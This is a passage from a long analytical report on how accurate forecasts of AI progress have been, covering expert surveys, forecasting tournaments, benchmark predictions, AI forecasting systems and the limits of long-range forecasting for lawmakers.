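| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026, judging from harder results |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, on a generous reading |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

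Alexander is scathing about the second survey. Nine milestones came sooner than the 2022 respondents expected, and eight of those came before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance of happening. Some, such as poker, had already been reached before anyone filled in the survey. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

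Alexander also notes that no milestone came later than expected, but none could have when he wrote in 2023, because the earliest median was 2024. The 2022 respondents were much closer than their predecessors on both mathematical milestones. With the 2026 results included, the first survey no longer looks so clearly better than the second.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than forecasts of when AI will do something "as well as a human". In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would have on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts were made through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had built, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests.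 MMLU is the 57-subject exam mentioned earlier. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool it.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on video and somewhat slower on the altered images.

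The 50.3% score on MATH came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published it on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. The forecasters still deserve criticism for treating a score like 50% as nearly impossible, but a single resolution date is a poor basis for judging how wrong they were.

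Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were bad at forecasting. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which made some look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without this limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. AI's score in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

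He suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. His evidence, which he admitted was thin, was that he had first thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too aggressive, and that someone had told his group the benchmark was pointless because AI was so far from solving it.

The second round changed Steinhardt's mind. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts of the best scores in June 2023, which turned out to be 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and slightly underestimated MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had seen the first round's results and had a month longer than Steinhardt. The MATH score fell within their range, but they again gave almost no probability to the actual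 MMLU score.

Steinhardt concluded in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that experts can forecast well when they write down numbers and have some reason to be careful. The remarks that had worried him a year earlier came from hallway conversations. Two benchmarks are not much evidence, and experts who volunteer forecasts may be better at it than those who don't. But the forecasts improved within a year, which matters for anyone considering annual revisions.

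The contest's original long-range forecasts were too low. In 2021 the forecasters expected AI to score 21% on MATH by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025. By mid-2022, AI had already come within two points of the 2025 forecast. By 2025 the best systems scored about 97% on a 500-question subset of the benchmark.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives the best comparison between subject experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, whom the organisers rewarded for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Hadshar, in an account written with the organisers, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025.

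Four of the resolved questions concerned AI test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The Olympiad question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

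| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Brier scores for the Olympiad are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both Brier scores are close to 1, the worst possible score. The experts had thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their score is only slightly better because Brier scores differ little between small and very small probabilities. The difference between 1 in 43 and 1 in 12 could matter a great deal to a legislature choosing which risks to prepare for.

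Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of bad forecasting than one, but these four were not independent. Faster progress in language models raised all four scores, so they are better seen as one large misjudgement than as four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

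Part of that misjudgement may have been about how much developers would spend on training. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted in 2023 that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The experts lowered their initial figures after discussion with the other participants, so the tournament's emphasis on persuasion may have made their forecast worse.

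Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile. A review of earlier research, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found surprisingly few studies comparing such groups, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals also performed about equally well.

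The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This improvement is several times the gap between the groups, so a government that wants good forecasts should focus more on asking enough people than on choosing whom to ask. For AI, enough experts may be hard to find. Hadshar reports answers from only five to nine domain experts on the tournament's questions about when AGI or similarly advanced AI would arrive.

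Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change method, but they did not beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Trend lines are likely to be accurate in those conditions, so the result does not show that one would have predicted the Olympiad gold. It does suggest a simple test for an official forecast that will trigger a law, which is whether the office making it has forecast more accurately than a trend line.

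### Whether experts always expect AI too late

The tournament's participants overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and domain experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

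The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Each subject had different experts, so this is weak evidence that experts in general tend to expect faster progress. Still, it is a reason not to treat the AI results as proof that experts are better forecasters. They may just be more optimistic about their own fields, which would make them seem better at forecasting whenever a field progresses quickly.

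The record on AI itself is also mixed. The 2016 respondents expected several games and robotics milestones too soon. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on altered images. The Metaculus crowd did well on MATH and MMLU in 2023, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts that year as another underestimate. In a survey about 2025 scores, the median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Still, between 2021 and 2025 most forecasters, and superforecasters especially, expected AI to improve at language and mathematics more slowly than it did.

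This narrower claim resolves much of the apparent conflict between the 2016 survey and the 2022 tournament. The survey's list mixed language and code with games and robots, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out and the total was about right. The tournament's four AI results were all about language and mathematics, with no opposite errors to offset the forecasters' mistake. The 2016 respondents made the same mistake on those subjects. Five of the six milestones that arrived earlier than they predicted involved language or code, and their worst misses were in mathematics.

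Alexander offers another explanation, which applies best to the two surveys. He suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten, whatever the current date. Someone who always says "seven years" will be right in 2016 about a milestone that arrives in 2023, but six years too late when asked again in 2022. The typical median date moved by three years between the surveys. It would have moved by six if respondents had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept giving the same dates. The cluster of ten-year answers in 2016 also supports his explanation, and suggests that some of the first survey's success was luck.

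Both explanations are reasons not to correct every expert date by the same amount. Moving all the 2016 dates earlier would have improved the forecasts for theorems and simple Python programs but made those for Starcraft and laundry less accurate, and Levermore's score for the whole list would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.29. A drafter could try a separate correction for each kind of task. But someone who did that in 2023 would probably have expected robots to keep reaching milestones later than forecast, and in 2026 a robot ran a half-marathon faster than any human had.

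## How accurate forecasting platforms and yearly surveys have been

Forecasters on Metaculus have done only slightly better than chance on AI questions. They can revise their forecasts and sometimes compete for prizes, so they should be more accurate than the researchers in the 2016 survey, who gave their dates once and gained nothing by being right.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. Forecasters predicted quantities such as the best score on a benchmark or the number of papers published in a subfield. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. An Open Philanthropy analyst then scored the site's last combined forecast before each question closed.

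The analyst used a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density a forecast gave to the true answer divided by the density under an even spread across the question's whole range. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the even spread, and a positive score means it did better. There is no limit to how low the score can fall when a forecast rules out what then happens.

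The average score was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions that asked for a number or a date. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, meaning they beat the even spread. The analyst suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that they attracted less effort despite the prizes. Part of the gap could also come from how people wrote the questions, because the even spread is easy to beat when a question covers a very wide range. In 2023, Metaculus looked at 152 resolved AI questions and similarly found that the forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than the site's average.

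To look for bias, the analyst checked where each true answer fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Over the whole tournament they were, but this was because opposite errors in different categories cancelled out, as in the 2016 survey. AI systems scored higher on benchmarks than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of publications grew less than expected. Economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

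The analyst doubted that the questions could show that AI advances quickly on tests and slowly in the world, though these results might suggest it. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference dates than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, or very soon after.

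Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas for a calibrated forecaster it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Unlucky deadlines do not explain the biggest misses. None of them resembled the MATH forecast in Steinhardt's contest, which turned out wrong because of a model published on the last day.

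Accuracy did not visibly fall as the gap between closing and resolution grew, but the test only compared questions under a year away with questions about two years away. It was also weak, with a 95% interval for the effect of −0.002 to 0.002 points per unit of time. If the unit is a day, as seems likely, an extra year could have taken up to 0.7 points off a forecaster's score, which is as much as the average score.

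### Forecasts for 2025

A government that updated an official forecast every year would need it to be accurate about twelve months ahead. The website AI Digest tested this kind of forecast with a survey around the end of 2024, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. The respondents were fairly junior, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they do not represent AI researchers in general.

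Five questions were about the best score on benchmarks related to AI research. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 equals a human expert's solution.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
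| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two rows have two starting scores because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. Epoch AI considers the median forecasts mostly good, except for Cybench. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result was 66.3%, but the forecast was almost 13 points below the later figure.

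Respondents gave two main reasons for their low Cybench forecasts. Some thought the tasks were hard, so they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because a system that does well at hacking contests attracts scrutiny. Their SWE-Bench Verified forecasts were too high, for reasons that Epoch AI still finds sensible: coding suits models that reason step by step, companies optimise for this benchmark in particular, and scores usually climb fast once they pass the middle of the range.

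The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks in the table. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The pooled median of 40% was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the result, with an average of about 81% across the five benchmarks. This is limited evidence of good calibration because hundreds of people were forecasting the same five results, and one more surprise like Cybench would have lowered the average noticeably.

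The survey respondents' good one-year record on benchmarks gives a legislature little help in choosing between their dates for HLMI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tentatively concludes that the world would "naively" seem to be on track for HLMI in 2030, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030. However, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, a difference well within chance. Two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about HLMI because they disagree about how much the scores matter.

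### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same respondents did worse on questions that were not about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the ranges they gave with 80% confidence contained the actual figure.

Part of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast amounted to 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. That is closer but still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Some respondents may have mistaken annualised revenue for the year's total, but most of those whose explanations were clear on this point had understood the difference.

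The survey's respondents made the opposite error about public opinion, overestimating the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share started at about 0.4%, and the median forecast was that it would reach 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. A few respondents had forecast more than 5%, expecting job losses or safety fears to alarm the public.

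Another group of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. (It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.) The Brier score for the three is:

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

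Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's accuracy. On the question with the largest error, many respondents reasoned that AI would struggle to invent new weapons, but OpenAI's criteria also covered giving real help to someone with basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon a model would do that.

Epoch AI thinks that the respondents did better on benchmarks partly because they had better data to extrapolate. Developers publish new scores on a fixed test every few weeks. A percentage score also cannot pass 100%, so anyone forecasting SWE-Bench Verified from 71.7% could be at most about 28 points too low. Revenue has no such limit, and it depends on prices, competitors and how fast customers change their habits, as well as on what the models can do. The polling question depended partly on events unrelated to AI, because it compared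 technology with every other problem facing the country. A rise in inflation, for example, could draw people's attention away from technology.

Forecasters sometimes underestimate AI's effects. In the Metaculus tournament, progress had been faster than expected on benchmarks and slightly slower than expected on economic indicators. In 2025, the benchmark forecasts were about right, but revenue was nearly double the forecast. A drafter who had lowered the revenue forecast because of the tournament's results would have made the error larger.

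### One forecaster's 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of the year, two of which can already be roughly checked.

Cotra's first forecast was a task time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest at the time was just under five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra forecast a longer horizon because the most recent doublings might have been faster. Her second forecast was a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. The best score was then 154 and had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so she simply extended the trend.

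Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called Cotra's software forecasts much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next Claude model, Opus 4.6. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't solve. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

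She also wondered whether the measure would stay meaningful. Few tasks inherently take a year. Teams divide most large software projects into shorter tasks, so an AI system that can reliably do two weeks' work might make progress on a project of any size. She thought this probably would not work fully, since someone still has to divide the project well.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The same month, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record index score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above what the earlier trend had implied. With seven weeks of the year left, Cotra's index forecast was therefore five points too low, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the old rate.

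METR added longer and more open-ended tasks before it reported 27 hours, so that figure is not quite on the same scale as her January forecast of 24 hours. This makes it harder to judge whether the forecast was as accurate as it looks, and whether her March revision was an overreaction. If a horizon of 12 hours in February had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 12 × 2^(9/3.6), or about 68 hours, by November, which is more than twice METR's figure. Either the February estimate was too high, or the new tasks are harder for AI than the old ones, or both.

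METR's measure also depends on uncertain estimates of how long people need for each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, a wider range than the one to which Cotra gave a 60% chance. Her forecast may have been good, but METR's measurements are too imprecise to show it. The same imprecision would make it hard to tell when a rule with a threshold of exactly 24 hours should take effect.

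Even precise figures would not show how useful the systems are at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

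Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the extrapolations overstate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of that gap may reflect which tasks employees choose to give AI. Even so, METR's trend alone is a poor basis for timing a retraining scheme meant to start when AI can do a month of an office worker's job.

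### AI systems as forecasters

A state that needed a new forecast every year or month might get it from AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7% after five minutes, for $8. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three forecasts are close, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right.

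The evidence for accuracy comes from shorter-term questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. This means only that the institute could not rule out equal accuracy, and the uncertainty ranges were wide. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

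Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered once and largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute also lists the old human data as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Metaculus has more recently compared ten professional forecasters, who can see and discuss each other's forecasts, with a team of the ten best bots, which cannot see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson's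 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from December, puts them at −0.26, far too small a gap between the teams to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he thinks AI is close to competing with the best human forecasters, a year after writing that it could not. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support his view. It is unclear whether AI will improve much beyond that. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance plays a large part in them. Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, calls this a good test and expects an answer within two years.

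Good Judgment's other main objection is that the systems may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench shows forecasters for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much forecasters improve on the price they are shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on the benchmark's index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi.

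Dominus also shows that index scores from different dates are not comparable. In April 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August their score had fallen 4.7 points, even though their forecasts had not changed. ForecastBench rescales every score by the difficulty of all its market questions, and the newer ones were harder. The rescaling lowers every score without changing the order, so it does not explain how Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions, all from one round.

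The results are good enough to justify trying AI on questions that resolve within a few months, such as next quarter's benchmark scores. They are much weaker evidence about AGI or other distant milestones. The questions in Metaculus' spring contest all resolved within about five months. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled. Forecasters could also start from the market price, but a milestone ten years away may have no useful price. The institute's own simple test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, when answering 50% to everything scores 50.

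Matching superforecasters is also a low standard for forecasts about AI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance. An AI forecaster that learned to imitate their caution could score well on elections and interest rates but still underestimate AI progress.

Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, set the numbers aside because he doubted that the systems were good at questions so unlike the ones they had practised on. That may be sound judgement, but a state whose law used AI forecasts as a trigger could not set aside an answer it disliked.

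## Whether accuracy lasts over several years

A forecaster who can predict next quarter's benchmark scores may be unable to help a legislature choose a date in the 2030s. Apart from those in the 2016 survey, the AI forecasts scored so far were made at most about four years ahead. Open Philanthropy checked whether Metaculus' AI forecasts were less accurate further ahead, but only out to about two years. Evidence on longer-range forecasts is limited and comes mostly from other subjects.

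### Old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far it could rely on the long-range forecasts behind its grants. His main finding was that little can be learned from past forecasting exercises.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer that beats people at chess might count, and so might one that can only pass IQ tests. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them started at age 15. Forecasters also rarely said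 how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to judge, because getting half of one's predictions right is a good result at 50% confidence but a poor one at 90%.

Muehlhauser suspects that many of these forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, the people who ran or funded the best-known long-range studies never went back to check them.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) similarly calls assessments of long-term accuracy "almost non-existent", because most studies of technology forecasts stop at three to five years. It describes one exception, a 30-year test of predictions about mental health care. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 5%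 of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, unless most of the scenarios were easy.

Another assessment counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon. By that standard, a 2026 forecast that AGI would arrive in 2046 would count as successful if AGI arrived between 2040 and 2052. That margin may be fair to the forecaster, but it is far too wide for a drafter who has to put one year in a statute.

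### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters well known, once saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" (quoted by Muehlhauser). In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) have since scored forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, and the results are somewhat more encouraging.

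Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. The researchers counted people as experts if they had studied or written about the subject professionally. The table gives the Brier scores and, as a benchmark, the score a forecaster would get by always stating the average rate.

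| Forecast horizon | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: average rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse over longer periods, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which raises the uncertainty term of the Brier score for every forecaster. The benchmark accounts for this and also benefits from hindsight. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' score was still half the benchmark's, so they had kept a good deal of skill. On borders, forecasters beat the benchmark by a third at five years but by only about a tenth at 25, and expertise made no difference.

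The nuclear result depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat every country at every forecast horizon as a separate case, 126 in all, although a forecaster who was right about Pakistan at ten years was very likely to be right at 25. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

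Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They also say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and AI has not been slow-moving. Experts can watch a country build a nuclear programme over several years, but outsiders may get no warning of a new AI training method. The study shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible on some subjects, but it gives little reason to think that AI is one of them.

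The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave it a lower chance over longer periods than this formula implies. An AI milestone's chance is unlikely to be the same in each period, but forecasters could easily repeat the error. Someone who starts from a forecast for 2030 and raises it to get one for 2050 will probably raise it too little.

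A single event can overturn a good forecasting record, as one of the 1997 questions shows. The nuclear experts put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. The arrival of AGI could likewise reverse the ranking of today's forecasters.

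### Sixty years of predicting human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of the predicted dates passed long ago. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 of these predictions. Armstrong reduced each to a single date, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Predictions often differed by 50 years, and about a third put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. One common explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career. Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, did not fit the data.

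Repeated predictions that AI is 20 years away are only weak evidence of bad forecasting. Suppose someone had said in 1960, 1980 and 2000 that AI had an even chance of arriving within 20 years. If those odds were right, there was still a one in eight chance that AI would fail to arrive all three times, which is too high for the three misses to prove that the forecasts were bad.

The study became known for a different claim, based on a mistake, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the two researchers had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not who they were. A journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert, and an AI researcher who used a model could be counted as a non-expert. Some people, including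 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding ten years later.

Armstrong also sorted the predictions by profession, and the groups differed considerably. Of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% were 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years away. The data are sparse and don't show which group is right.

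AI Impacts, the research group that published the correction, thinks published predictions are biased toward early dates for two reasons. Optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. A survey of all the authors at a conference avoids the second problem but not the first. AI Impacts guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative.

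### Calibration on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms have far more data than Tetlock had, but most of it covers only a few years. Rethink Priorities analysed 798 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and about 47,500 predictions from PredictionBook, a less formal site where users judge the outcomes themselves. On Metaculus, the average Brier score worsened from 0.151 for forecasts made less than a year ahead to 0.169 for the group made furthest ahead. On PredictionBook, it improved from 0.162 for forecasts made less than a year ahead to 0.140 for those made more than five years ahead.

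PredictionBook's users probably asked easier questions about the distant future, which would explain why their forecasts appeared more accurate five years ahead than one. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav compared forecasts on the same question and found that on both sites they became more accurate as the date of the answer approached.

Events also happened less often than forecasters predicted, and on both sites this gap was wider for events further in the future. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data from the more active users. It would lower a 50% forecast to about 45% for an event less than a year away and to about 32% for one more than five years away. The organisation treats these figures as a rough guide to the direction of the error. A drafter should not apply them to AI, since the questions covered many subjects. Forecasts of AI's language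 and mathematics scores between 2021 and 2025 were mostly too low, and this correction would have made them worse.

AI forecasts can also look too cautious when they are not. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and ten do arrive by then. Three of those ten arrive by the end of 2026, so their questions resolve Yes, but no question can resolve No until the deadline. Anyone who scores the resolved questions at the end of 2026 will find that all three events happened, although each was given only a 50% chance.

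*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found this effect in real data. Of 2,018 Metaculus events with outcomes by August 2024, only 35 had a scheduled resolution date still to come, but those 35 visibly changed the calibration curve. The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, whatever its answer. The bias matters for AI because many of the best-known questions have deadlines in the 2030s or later, and the first to resolve will be those on which AI progressed fastest.

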